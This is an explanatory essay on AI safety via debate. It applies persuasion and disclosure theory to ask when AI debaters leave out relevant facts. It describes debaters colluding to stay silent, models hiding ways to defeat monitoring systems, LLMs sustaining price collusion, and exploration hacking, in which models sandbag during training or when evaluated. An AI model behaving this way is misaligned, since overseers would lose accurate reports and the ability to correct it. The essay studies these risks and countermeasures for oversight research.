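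Economists explain this with an argument called unravelling. A seller with the best product proves its quality. The seller with the next best product then has to do the same, or buyers will assume that it belongs with the worse ones, and so on, until buyers treat silence as a sign of the worst quality. But the argument works only if buyers know what the seller is silent about, and the couple in the house debate had not thought about roads.

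Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that unravelling can also fail when the decision maker has only a few possible actions. Suppose a dealer's car has a quality of 8, 5 or 2, each equally likely, and a customer will buy any car with an expected quality of at least 4. If dealers always stay silent, the customer expects a quality of 5 and buys. The dealer with the best car gains nothing by proving its quality, because the customer is buying anyway. A customer who gets the worst car would have refused it if they had known its quality. If the customer could instead decide how much to buy, the dealer with the best goods would have a reason to prove their quality. A judge who can only name a winner is in the same position as the car buyer.

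*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how little a person may learn from one AI adviser with the wrong goal. In the paper's model, the person guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the adviser's goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. The adviser commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and the person knows the rule.

Suppose a buyer wants to know which of ten houses are structurally sound, and each has an independent 30% chance of being sound. On average, three are sound. An adviser who wants the buyer to accept as many as possible recommends the three sound houses and three of the seven unsound ones. Each recommended house now has an even chance of being sound, which is just enough for the buyer to accept it. The buyer is right about seven houses, the three sound ones and the four that the adviser didn't recommend.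 The buyer would also have been right about seven by rejecting all ten without advice.

Yachbes and Tardos proved that when the facts are independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves the person no better off than before. When the facts are connected, the person may gain something, but the number of correct guesses can't rise by more than half. The largest gain they constructed was about 26%, in an example with six questions.

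### How a rival changes this

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to help a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Supporters of debate would most like to rely on this result, since the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters. Milgrom and Roberts also found that in other situations, good decisions may require both competing parties and a sceptical decision maker.

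Later work often uses a framework called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender, such as a lobbyist, chooses in advance what evidence to produce. A receiver, such as a politician, knows how the sender chose the evidence, updates correctly on the result and then acts. The ten-houses model is an example with one sender.

With several senders, each can add to what the receiver learns but can't take away what the others have revealed, even if it would prefer the receiver to know less. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) use this to show that a situation isn't an equilibrium if any sender would prefer the receiver to know more and can supply the extra information on its own.

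Competition between senders tends to increase disclosure, but Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that its effect is ambiguous in general. They identified the condition under which competing senders, whatever they want, can't reveal strictly less than they would if they cooperated to maximise their joint payoff. Each sender must be able, alone, to move the receiver from what the others have revealed to any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. This result covers senders who don't choose their evidence at random.

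The condition holds, for example, when each sender chooses what to present from a shared collection of facts. Two debaters who have read the same documents are in roughly this situation. But the condition only compares competition with cooperation. If neither sender cares about a fact, both can leave it out whether they compete or cooperate.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that competition helps. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared people who persuaded alone with pairs who competed, taking turns to reveal information publicly. The pairs revealed more in total, and the first person in each pair used noisy evidence less than the lone persuaders did.

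### When every equilibrium reveals everything

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied the case closest to debate, in which the senders' payoffs always add up to zero. The game has three steps:

1. Each sender chooses a test that will produce evidence about the true state of the world. The tests are independent of one another, like reports from separate experts.
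2. The receiver sees which tests the senders chose and how they came out, and updates correctly.
3. The senders receive payoffs that depend on what the receiver now believes.

There is always an equilibrium in which every sender reveals everything. If Bob will reveal the truth anyway, Alice's choice makes no difference, so she may as well reveal it too. Ravindran and Cui asked when this is the only possible outcome.

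A trial shows why silence is often a mistake. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 60% likely to be guilty. If the defence reveals nothing, the prosecution can choose a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. Exactly 60% of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 50. The defence could have cut this to 30 convictions by revealing whether each defendant was guilty.

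Ravindran and Cui extend this reasoning to partial disclosure. Each side can guarantee itself the payoff from full disclosure by revealing everything. Since the payoffs add up to zero, neither side can get more than that in equilibrium. But if the receiver remains unsure about something that affects the payoffs, one side can get more by producing evidence strong enough to push the receiver's beliefs to a point that favours that side, so the situation can't have been an equilibrium.

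For any two possible states, such as "the chemical is harmful" and "the chemical is harmless", a sender's payoff can be graphed against the probability that the receiver assigns to the first. If the graph is a straight line, the sender doesn't care how much the receiver learns about which state is true, because the gains and losses from new evidence cancel out on average. If the graph bends or jumps, the sender does care. Ravindran and Cui proved that every equilibrium reveals everything if and only if, for every pair of states, at least one sender's graph is not a straight line.

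They call straight lines a "knife-edge case", because a payoff graph drawn at random would almost never be straight. But straight lines are common when the receiver chooses from a short list of actions. If the same action is best in both states, it is also best at every probability in between, so senders who care only about the action get the same payoff throughout and the graph is flat. In this setting, except in special cases involving exact ties, every equilibrium reveals everything if and only if the receiver has a different best action in every state.

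Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this demanding requirement can't be met when there are more possible states than actions. A judge who chooses between two debaters has only two actions, while a dispute about flood defences involves very many possible states.

Ravindran and Cui's example has two lobbyists and a politician. The threat from climate change is low, medium or high, and the politician can do nothing, pass a weak law or pass a strong one. The oil lobbyist gets 1 if nothing happens, 0.5 for a weak law and 0 for a strong one, and the environmental lobbyist gets the reverse. If the politician would respond to a medium threat with a weak law, each threat level calls for a different action, and the lobbyists reveal the exact threat level in every equilibrium.

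If the politician would pass the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, the lobbyists may never reveal which of the two it is. Once the politician knows that the threat isn't low, revealing more wouldn't change which law passes. The politician still chooses the best law without this information, but would want it if they later had to decide how high to build a sea wall.

More generally, Ravindran and Cui showed that the senders in these games reveal enough to remove all further conflict between them, but they don't have to reveal more.

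### Applying the condition to the fishery

Suppose that in the flood debate, either both plans destroy the fishery or both spare it. The judge can choose only plan A or plan B, and plan A is better in either case, so the debater for A wins whatever probability the judge assigns to the harm. Both payoff graphs are therefore flat, and there are equilibria in which neither debater mentions the fishery.

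In other equilibria, one or both debaters mention the consideration. The debaters are indifferent between mentioning it and omitting it, so the theorem doesn't determine which will happen. If mentioning it has even a small disadvantage, such as using up a statement that a debater could use for something else, they will omit it.

Suppose we add a debater who argues for doing nothing. If the judge assigns probability q to the loss of the fishery, plan A is worth 10 − 4q and doing nothing is worth 7. Plan A wins if q is below 75%, and doing nothing wins if q is above that. The payoffs of these two debaters jump at 75%, so their graphs are no longer straight lines. In every equilibrium, the judge now learns whether the plans would destroy the fishery.

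If a decision maker can add one more expert, Ravindran and Cui recommend choosing the one who disagrees most with the others. The flood example shows that the disagreement has to be about the relevant question. The debaters for A and B are completely opposed on which plan should win, but neither has any reason to argue against building.

A principal may also be a group, such as a town council, whose members want different things. In an example from Ravindran and Cui, two politicians compete for three voters, and there are two equally likely states of the world.

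- One voter slightly prefers politician 1 in the first state and strongly prefers politician 2 in the second.
- Another slightly prefers politician 1 in the second state and strongly prefers politician 2 in the first.
- The remaining voter always prefers politician 1.

If the voters know nothing about the state, politician 2 wins two votes to one. If they know the state, one of the two undecided voters always switches to politician 1, who then wins. Politician 1 therefore has a reason to reveal the state, and the voters learn it in every equilibrium. Opposed interests force disclosure here, but two of the three voters do worse on average than they would have without the information.

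### When competition reduces disclosure

In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, competition between two drug companies keeps consumers ignorant. Each company's drug has a one in five chance of being high quality, and each company can either test its own drug publicly or do nothing. Half of consumers always buy a drug and choose the one they expect to be better. The other half buy only if they are more than 50% sure that a drug is high quality.

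| Who tests | Company 1's expected share of consumers | Company 2's expected share of consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 34% | 34% |

Each company does better by not testing, whatever the other does. Testing would reduce its share from 25% to 20% if its rival doesn't test, and from 40% to 34% if its rival does. So neither company tests, although both would sell more if they both did. A merger would solve the problem, because the merged company would test both drugs.

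This example differs from debate in two ways. The companies' sales don't add up to a fixed total, so they have a joint interest in testing. And each company can produce evidence only about its own drug. If each could commission trials that compared both drugs, Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition would hold, and a merger could not lead to more disclosure.

Even when senders compete directly for one customer, they may not disclose everything if each has information only about its own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies this case and finds that senders disclose more as their number grows, but that each discloses fully only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

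*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) examines two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. The buyer takes the product that is more likely to be good, provided it has at least an even chance of being good. Suppose each product independently has a 30% chance of being good, and the buyer chooses at random when the two look equally good. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale about 26% of the time. But if one stays honest, the other can make a sale 42% of the time by recommending its product whenever it is good and in three out of seven cases when it is bad, so it isn't an equilibrium for both to be honest.

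Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can fix this by committing in advance to a different rule for choosing. For any starting beliefs about the two products, some rule, possibly a randomized one, makes honesty an equilibrium and gives the buyer the highest possible payoff. The buyer has to stick to the rule even if the sellers' reports make another choice look better.

Competition can reduce disclosure even in a zero-sum game if the senders have too few kinds of evidence to choose from. Ravindran and Cui constructed an example in which the receiver starts out 50% sure of something. One sender wins if the receiver ends up exactly 25% or 75% sure, and the other wins at exactly 26% or 74%. Each sender has a test that would move the receiver to one of its own targets, and a nearly useless test that shifts the receiver's belief by about 1 percentage point. Either sender can also choose to run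 no informative test.

Either sender alone would use the informative test, but when both are present they use the nearly useless one, because it is enough to move the receiver's belief off the other's targets. The receiver ends up between 47% and 53% sure, and has learned less than it would have from either sender alone. These payoffs are very artificial, but the example shows that strict opposition isn't enough to produce disclosure, and that the senders also need suitable evidence.

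The evidence doesn't have to be very flexible. In another of Ravindran and Cui's examples, two lobbyists can choose only how many people a scientist will test for the effects of a chemical. If they can choose any number, and complete proof is also available, the truth still comes out in every equilibrium for almost all payoffs.

Disclosure is less predictable when the senders' interests are only partly opposed. Ravindran and Cui report that adding a sender can then create an equilibrium with less information than before, and that increasing the disagreement between two senders can have the same effect. But if full disclosure is the only equilibrium in a zero-sum game, the equilibria of nearly zero-sum games are close to full disclosure.

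This reassurance doesn't apply to the fishery in the two-plan debate, because full disclosure isn't the only equilibrium there. If both debaters had even a slight outside reason to protect the flood defence industry, neither would mention the fishery.

### How well the assumptions fit AI debaters

The models assume a rational receiver who draws the correct conclusion from every piece of evidence. The simple argument about d assumes only that the judge is predictable, but a judge's errors can still affect what the debaters raise. If a judge doesn't see why a fact matters, they give it no weight, so d is zero and the debaters have no reason to mention it. If a judge reacts to style, d depends on presentation as well as content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses instructions that keep a debater's facts, citations and conclusion the same while changing the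 style of the statement, a kind of test that can separate the effect of style from that of evidence.

Debaters who expect different reactions from the judge are probably less of a problem in AI debate than among people, because two copies of one model trained against the same judge should make similar predictions. If a debater wrongly expects that raising some subject will hurt its case, training can correct this too, but only if the debater sometimes raises the subject and sees how the judge reacts.

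The assumption that evidence can be verified is reasonable for some considerations. A debater can quote the council's plan for the bypass, and the judge can look it up. The assumption is less reasonable for forecasts. The debater for doing nothing may be right that the flood plans would destroy the fishery, but its opponents can produce a more optimistic forecast. If the judge can't tell which forecast is better, the debater may gain very little by raising the harm. Considerations that are hard to prove are therefore less likely to come up, even if they matter just as much.

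Bayesian persuasion also assumes commitment. The sender chooses a rule for reporting before knowing the facts, and the receiver knows the rule. Collina and colleagues suggest that releasing an AI model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is such a commitment. Users learn from experience how the model behaves. But a judge who has never noticed that a model tends to omit some kinds of facts doesn't know its reporting rule in the sense the theory requires.

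AI debaters may also know the facts before they choose what to say. Ravindran and Cui found that full disclosure usually survives if the senders start with some private information, but their result doesn't cover senders who are already certain of the truth, such as a debater that has read about the bypass in the council's plan. Milgrom and Roberts's work on verifiable information is a better guide here than the models with commitment.

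The order of play can also affect disclosure. Debaters take turns, whereas the senders in Ravindran and Cui's main model choose their tests at the same time. Ravindran and Cui show that for some payoffs, simultaneous choices always lead to full disclosure but choices made in turn may not, whichever sender goes first. Their senders choose only once each, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a debate with many rounds.

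Equal access to information is easy to arrange when both debaters are copies of the same model and can read the same documents. Each can then expose whatever the other hides, but they are also likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Debaters from different companies, or with access to different databases, may know more between them, but each may be able to hide facts that the other can't discover. The results on sellers who know only their own products apply to such debaters.

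Finally, debaters may want something other than to win. Collina and colleagues study AI advisers that want to influence what the user does. In their example, a doctor consults several AI models, each of which wants good treatment for patients but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. Each drug has only one manufacturer, so these biases conflict, and averaging the models' goals gives the doctor's own goal.

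More generally, their condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals is within a small error ε of the user's goal, apart from a constant. They proved that, if one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, the user does at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium with the biased advisers. The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to being fully helpful. Since the weighted average of their goals is close to the user's goal, the user can't gain much from such a switch either, and so must already be doing nearly as well as with a fully helpful adviser. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this work to many users and finds that competition in a personalised market forces the advisers to reveal full information.

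The averaging fails when all the companies share a bias, which is also why the fishery stays hidden. Suppose every company also prefers that patients take some drug rather than none. No weighting of the models' goals can cancel that preference, however many companies take part. The theorem then allows a loss that grows with the shared bias, and the doctor may not find out that a patient would be better off without any drug.

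## Collusion and other reasons for both debaters to stay silent

Two debaters can't both gain from silence if their rewards always add up to the same total and they want nothing except reward. Either condition can fail. A designer may change the rewards for a sensible reason without noticing that the change gives both debaters an interest in keeping quiet. The debaters may also share aims unrelated to winning.

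### Rewards that both debaters can lose

Kovařík and Carey warn that some rules give AI debaters incentives of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Examples are penalising both debaters if the judge ends up confused and rewarding both if both made good proposals. Such rules may seem fair, and they could well make discussions between people more productive.

Kovařík illustrates the danger with a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but it would also carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

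Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, and the debater starts with an even chance of winning. If the judge follows the explanation, that chance rises to 55%.

- If the debater stays silent, its expected reward is 0.5.
- If it speaks and confusion means a draw, it can expect 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545.
- If it speaks and confusion means that both lose, it can expect 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

Under the harsher rule, the opponent's expected reward also falls, from 0.5 to 0.405. Both debaters therefore prefer a debate in which the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. A debater that is ahead has even more to lose from confusion. With these numbers, only a debater with less than a 45% chance of winning would mention the flaw.

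A shared bonus can have the same effect. For example, suppose two debaters each propose a design for a bridge. Each design has a hidden flaw, and each debater knows about the flaw in the other's design. A win is worth 1, and both debaters receive a bonus if the judge thinks both designs are good. If neither mentions a flaw, each can expect 0.5 plus the bonus. If only one reveals the other's flaw, it is certain to win and gets 1, but no bonus. If both reveal flaws, each can expect 0.5.

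With a bonus of 0.3, whoever speaks last would get 0.8 for staying silent and 1 for exposing its opponent, so it attacks. The other debater can foresee this and has to attack as well, or it will get nothing. The judge therefore hears about both flaws. With a bonus of 0.6, the last speaker would get 1.1 for staying silent, which is more than it could get by attacking. The other debater has no reason to attack first, since that would leave it with 0.5, so the judge hears about neither flaw. The debaters switch from attacking to staying silent when the bonus exceeds half the value of a win.

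Recent theoretical work has kept the debaters' rewards zero-sum. In the prover-estimator protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score.

### A verdict of "neither"

Letting the judge answer "neither", instead of having to choose plan A or plan B, could bring the fishery into the flood defence debate. Whether this works depends on what reward the debaters get for a "neither" verdict.

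Suppose that if nobody mentions the fishery, plan A wins 60% of the time and plan B 40%. If somebody mentions it, the judge answers "neither" 80% of the time. The remaining 20% splits in the same proportion as before, so plan A wins 12% of the time and plan B 8%.

| What happens | Expected reward for A's debater | Expected reward for B's debater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the fishery | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
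| Somebody does, and "neither" pays both nothing | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Somebody does, and "neither" pays each half a win | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |

If a "neither" verdict gives the debaters no reward, both stay silent about the fishery, because each would lose four fifths of its expected reward if it came up. The rule seems natural, since neither plan deserved to win, but it is worse than having no "neither" verdict at all. When the judge had to pick a plan, the debaters were indifferent about mentioning the fishery. Now both have a strong incentive to hide it, and that incentive grows as the harm becomes more convincing. A debater would mention the fishery only if its chance of winning had been below 20%, even if doing so guaranteed it victory whenever the judge still picked a plan.

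If "neither" counts as half a win for each debater, the debater for plan B gains 0.08 by mentioning the fishery. Its opponent loses the same amount but can't prevent the disclosure. The town then learns that doing nothing may be better than either plan.

Designers should keep the total reward the same whatever the verdict, so the right score for "neither" depends on the scale. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, giving each debater 0 for "neither" keeps the total constant. But if a win scores 1 and a loss 0, giving each debater 0 means that both lose.

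This remedy has a limit. If a debater's chance of winning is p before disclosure, the chance of "neither" afterwards is n, and the rest splits as before, disclosure changes its expected reward by

n × (½ − p).

The debater that is behind gains, and the one that is ahead loses. Neither gains when the two are evenly matched (p is ½), and the one behind gains little when the contest is close. A debater with a 48% chance of winning would gain 0.016 by raising the fishery in this example, so it would leave the fishery out if it could instead use the statement to raise its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Close contests are likely to be common, because people tend to shortlist options of similar quality and the two debaters are often copies of one model.

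An uneven split of the reward can give one debater a reason to speak. If a verdict of "neither" gave 0.7 to B's debater and 0.3 to A's, the total would stay at 1, and in an even contest B's debater would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.66 by bringing up the fishery. But it would also have a reason to attack both plans when one of them was good. An equal split creates a milder version of this problem. A debater with only a 10% chance of winning would gain 0.32 in expected reward from any alarming claim, true or false, that made "neither" 80% likely. Its opponent would lose just as much and would try to refute the claim, so the outcome depends on whether the judge can follow the refutation.

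### Aims that both debaters share

Constant-sum rewards don't guarantee that the debaters have opposing aims. Training reinforces behaviour that wins debates, but the resulting model may pursue something that only accompanied winning during training. For example, if judges usually praised the debater they chose, a model might learn to seek praise. A judge can praise both debaters, so two such models could both get praise in a polite debate where neither embarrasses the other.

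Debaters that are copies of the same model also share the same earlier training, which may have made them reluctant to criticise the company that built them. Researchers worry more about a model that avoids telling people anything that would help them restrict it. Two copies of such a model might debate which of two monitoring systems a company should install to watch its AI agents. If both copies know a trick that defeats both systems, revealing it wouldn't favour either side, and each copy has the same reason to keep it secret.

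Most debate experiments assume that the debaters will compete. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested debate with models of many different strengths, assumes that both debaters argue in earnest and lists this assumption as a limitation, since advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that the debaters could hold a further debate about whether one of them is arguing unfairly, but they think this might be even harder to judge than the original question. A further debate would also do little against collusion, because one of the colluding debaters would have to make the accusation.

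### Silence without an agreement

Debaters that are copies of the same model can both stay silent without agreeing to or signaling each other, because each can work out what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the AI research agent in their proposal. They plan to reset the agent regularly so that one run can't pass plans to the next, but they note that the runs might still coordinate because the same underlying system produces all of them.

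The best evidence that AI models can sustain this kind of cooperation comes from pricing experiments. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put language models in charge of four competing firms. In each round, every model set a price after seeing up to 20 earlier rounds of prices and its own results. The models could not communicate. Lee instructed them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated every combination of models 20 times, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as the settings allowed.

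The firms had a strong incentive to undercut each other. If all four charged the price that maximised their joint profit, about 2.05, each earned 0.20 per round. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 would have earned 0.34 for as long as the others held theirs. Yet when all four firms used the same Claude model, they earned 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using GPT earned none of it because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

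Lee's results give only weak support to the idea that debaters from different companies would be safer than two copies of one model. Overall, markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only markets in which all four firms used different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Instructing debaters not to collude may not help much either. Lee describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which telling models not to collude didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

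Collusion is easier in price competition than in debate for two reasons. High prices increase the sellers' combined profit, whereas silence can't increase the combined reward of two debaters in a constant-sum game. The sellers also met 200 times and could punish a firm that cut its price, while a debater usually has no memory of earlier debates. So Lee's results suggest that models could both keep silent if both gained from it, as they would if "neither" gave them no reward. Whether both gain depends on their rewards and aims.

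Economists also disagree about what these experiments show. Lee cites studies in which prices look collusive only because the pricing algorithms have not tried enough alternatives. Two debaters could stay silent about a subject for the same reason, even if they had no shared aim.

### Whether training would break the silence

Reinforcement learning trains debaters by trial and error, so it can't strengthen a behaviour they never try. If a debater mentioned a certain subject in only one debate out of ten million, a training run of a million debates would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. Some common algorithms have the model attempt the same question several times and compare the rewards. If every attempt leaves out the same fact, the comparison can't show how including it would have changed the reward.

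A model that understood this could use it to influence its own training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that withholds certain good counterarguments to keep people from finding out about them. The debater omits them strategically, giving up reward in the current debate to avoid learning to disclose them.

The UK AI Security Institute also published Buhl and colleagues' proposal on an online forum, where a commenter argued that intelligent debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Buhl, who posts there as marie db, shared the worry and replied that a debater that deliberately passes over a flaw in its opponent's argument could get more reward by pointing it out. So if developers can verify that further exploration would bring no significant gain, they have some evidence that the debater is not colluding in this way. Buhl and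 colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee.

One advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to find out what a debater wants or whether it is scheming. They need to show only that it isn't giving up much reward. The same evidence would also count against silence that came from poor exploration without any intent. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to obtain it:

- Train another model to predict how much reward a debater would gain from further exploration.
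- Have a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best ones. The improvement gives a rough minimum for what more training should achieve.
- Keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.
- Inspect the model's internal workings for signs that training stopped because of poor exploration, and not because the debaters had found their best strategies.
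- Build models that deliberately hold back and find out which training methods overcome this.

They admit that nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they call this a major gap in their argument. They expect that closing it will take new methods for examining models from the inside. A shared aim could also defeat some of these tests. For example, further training may not get the opponent to speak up if it has the same reason to stay silent as the fixed debater.

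Another participant in the forum discussion was more pessimistic. They thought developers could deal with some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of ability, but that a general solution would be almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Such a solution would have to get a model to reveal any information it has that people can check, even an arbitrary password it would never produce by chance. The critic added that exploration is hard even for a willing debater, because the number of possible debates is enormous. Debaters will probably also keep improving the longer they train, so developers won't know when the debaters are good enough.

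Most omissions should be easier to uncover than a password. A model that has read about a planned bypass will usually mention it in reply to a neutral question, so it would probably also mention it in some debates unless something prevented it. When the two debaters are copies that learn from the same results, a disclosure that wins a debate for one can train both to disclose. Omissions are harder to uncover when a model avoids a subject so consistently that it never makes the winning disclosure.

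### Models that hold back during training

Experiments have shown that models can be taught to resist training in this way. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform badly on certain tasks, then tried to restore their performance by rewarding success.

The outcome depended strongly on how a model held back. One model had learned to answer four-option questions incorrectly by picking any of the wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 25%, the level of random guessing, to more than 50%. Another had learned to always pick the shortest answer. Its accuracy didn't improve at all, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model. This suggests that omission may be hard to eliminate, since leaving out a subject whenever it comes up is also a simple, fixed rule.

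A model can also hold back selectively. Jang and colleagues trained a coding model that passed about 65% of tests normally but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that safety researchers were evaluating it. When they rewarded it for good code in both situations, the most thoroughly trained version still did badly in the evaluations and as well as before elsewhere. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build AI debaters that persistently underperform on some topics but not on others. Exploration hacking is usually defined as requiring a model that knows it is in training and acts strategically. In a companion post, Brown and colleagues argue for treating it as one example of an undesired behaviour and studying how reinforcement learning removes such behaviours in general.

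Fairly simple countermeasures worked against Jang and colleagues' models. Another AI model could tell these models from really incapable ones by reading only their final outputs. Showing the coding model examples of good solutions restored its ability within about 100 training steps. Jang and colleagues expected the countermeasures to work because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow training that is easy to undo.

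Both countermeasures are harder to apply to omissions, because a monitor reading a debate has to recognise that something is missing, and a developer writing examples of good debates has to know the missing fact already. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends training debaters intensively on flaws that people already know about or have inserted on purpose, if the debaters almost never point out useful flaws. Developers would then have to hope that the habit carries over to flaws that only the debaters know. *Notes* also suggests training a varied group of AI systems on the best attempts by any of them, so that if even one system speaks up, the others can learn to do the same.

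Without special training, the most capable models available in early 2026 sometimes reasoned about limiting their own exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when their instructions supplied it. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models could already plan to limit their exploration but had little tendency to carry out such plans. According to the paper, a model with that tendency could undermine several kinds of safety argument, including those based on debate.

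### Silence that costs nothing

Exploration guarantees apply only to silence that lowers a debater's reward. In the flood debate with only two possible verdicts, leaving out the fishery doesn't lower a debater's reward, so exploration would not find a more rewarding strategy. The fishery can therefore stay hidden even if the developers have a perfect exploration guarantee.

Even when a debate ends in a correct verdict, the debaters have some freedom to choose which true statements they make. A debater can use this freedom to pursue a second aim while keeping an acceptable chance of winning. Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom mathematically and show that a slant too small for the opponent to challenge in any single round can still have a large effect over a long debate.

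They propose letting the opponent challenge either an error in one round or a persistent slant across several recent rounds. They prove that this works against the kind of slant they study, provided it isn't too small. A debater with a correct claim and no slant keeps at least a 60% chance of winning, while a slanted one wins at most once in 150 debates. Looking at more rounds together reveals smaller slants. The judge then has more to check when the opponent makes a challenge, but the debaters' work in each round stays the same.

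This check compares a debater's reports with human judgements on the same points. If neither debater mentions the fishery, there is no report to compare. The check also relies on the opponent to make the challenge, which a colluding opponent would not do.

### When the judge takes part

The AI model that stands in for human judges in most training debates could also collude. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is that the judge model would deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in cooperation with the system being trained. They suggest testing whether it is capable of the planning and deception this would take, but leave open whether such tests could be conclusive for a very capable judge.

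In the forum discussion, Buhl acknowledged that the proposal contains little about this danger. Exploration guarantees might in principle help here too. The judge model could also be much less capable than the debaters, since it needs only human-level ability in a narrower field. It might then be unable to manipulate its own training.

If both debaters are trying only to win, a colluding judge could teach them during training to leave out a subject by giving it no weight whenever either of them raises it. An exploration guarantee would then correctly show that the debaters are not giving up any reward. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much less useful when the reward may be wrong, because more exploration then doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes.

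Developers can test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with those of people. To detect this kind of collusion, however, they need debates in which somebody raises the sensitive subject, and training stops producing these once the debaters have learned to avoid it. The developers would then have to write such debates themselves, which they can do only for subjects they have thought of.

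## How judges respond when evidence is missing

A debater's incentive to leave out a fact depends partly on how the judge responds to omissions. Hiding unfavorable facts gains a debater nothing if the judge assumes the worst about any subject the debaters avoid, but it can work if the judge overlooks whatever nobody mentions.

### Why silence should count as bad news

A small game with one adviser shows the steps of the unravelling argument. The adviser sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it to the judge or stay silent, but can't show a false number. The judge then tries to guess the number accurately, while the adviser wants the guess to be high.

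1. If advisers never showed their numbers, the judge would guess 3, the average. An adviser with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing it.
2. Once those advisers speak up, silence means that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so the judge guesses 2. An adviser with a 3 now does better by showing it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, so the judge guesses 1.5, and an adviser with a 2 shows it.
4. Only an adviser with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, so a judge who hears nothing guesses 1.

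The judge learns the number every time, but only by following the argument to the end. An adviser stays silent if its number is lower than what the judge would guess after silence. If the judge would guess 2.5, advisers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, which is 40% of them, and the judge overestimates their numbers by 1 on average. If the judge would guess 1.5, only advisers with a 1 stay silent, and the error falls to 0.5. So a judge can deter some omissions even if it is less suspicious than it should be in theory.

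### How suspicious people are in practice

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to give private information to a receiver. They also asked the players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

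Jin and colleagues found that many receivers who did not get repeated feedback were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggest that they thought the withheld information was more favorable than it was. Feedback should help, because a receiver who guesses 2.5 after every silence and keeps learning that the number was 1 or 2 has a reason to guess lower.

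The judge of an AI debate usually gets little feedback about what the debaters left out. Researchers can tell a judge whether the verdict was correct, but they can't identify omissions unless someone has checked for them. The town that builds a flood defence may learn of its effect on the fishery when the fish disappear, but that would be long after the debate, and the town may not hold another one for decades.

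The debaters are in a much better position. During training they see how the judge reacts in a very large number of debates, so they can learn how much omission the judge will tolerate. The senders in Jin and colleagues' game predicted receivers well, and trained debaters should predict a judge at least as well if the judge's habits stay the same.

### When both debaters stay silent

A judge can hold silence against both debaters at once. In the flood defence example, the judge values the two plans at 10 and 9, and doing nothing at 7. Suppose the judge knows that flood defences sometimes destroy a fishery, which would be a loss of 4, and that both debaters have read a survey of the river. If neither debater mentions the survey, the judge assumes that either plan would destroy the fishery and lowers their values to 6 and 5, which are both below the value of doing nothing.

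If the judge has to pick a plan, plan A still wins despite the judge's suspicion. But a judge who is allowed to answer "neither" will now do so. If the survey had found no danger to the fishery, the debater for plan A could have quoted it and won, so the judge can conclude from the silence that the survey found harm. The town makes the right choice even though nobody told it about the fishery.

This works even if a "neither" verdict pays both debaters nothing, because silence leads this judge to the same verdict as disclosure would.

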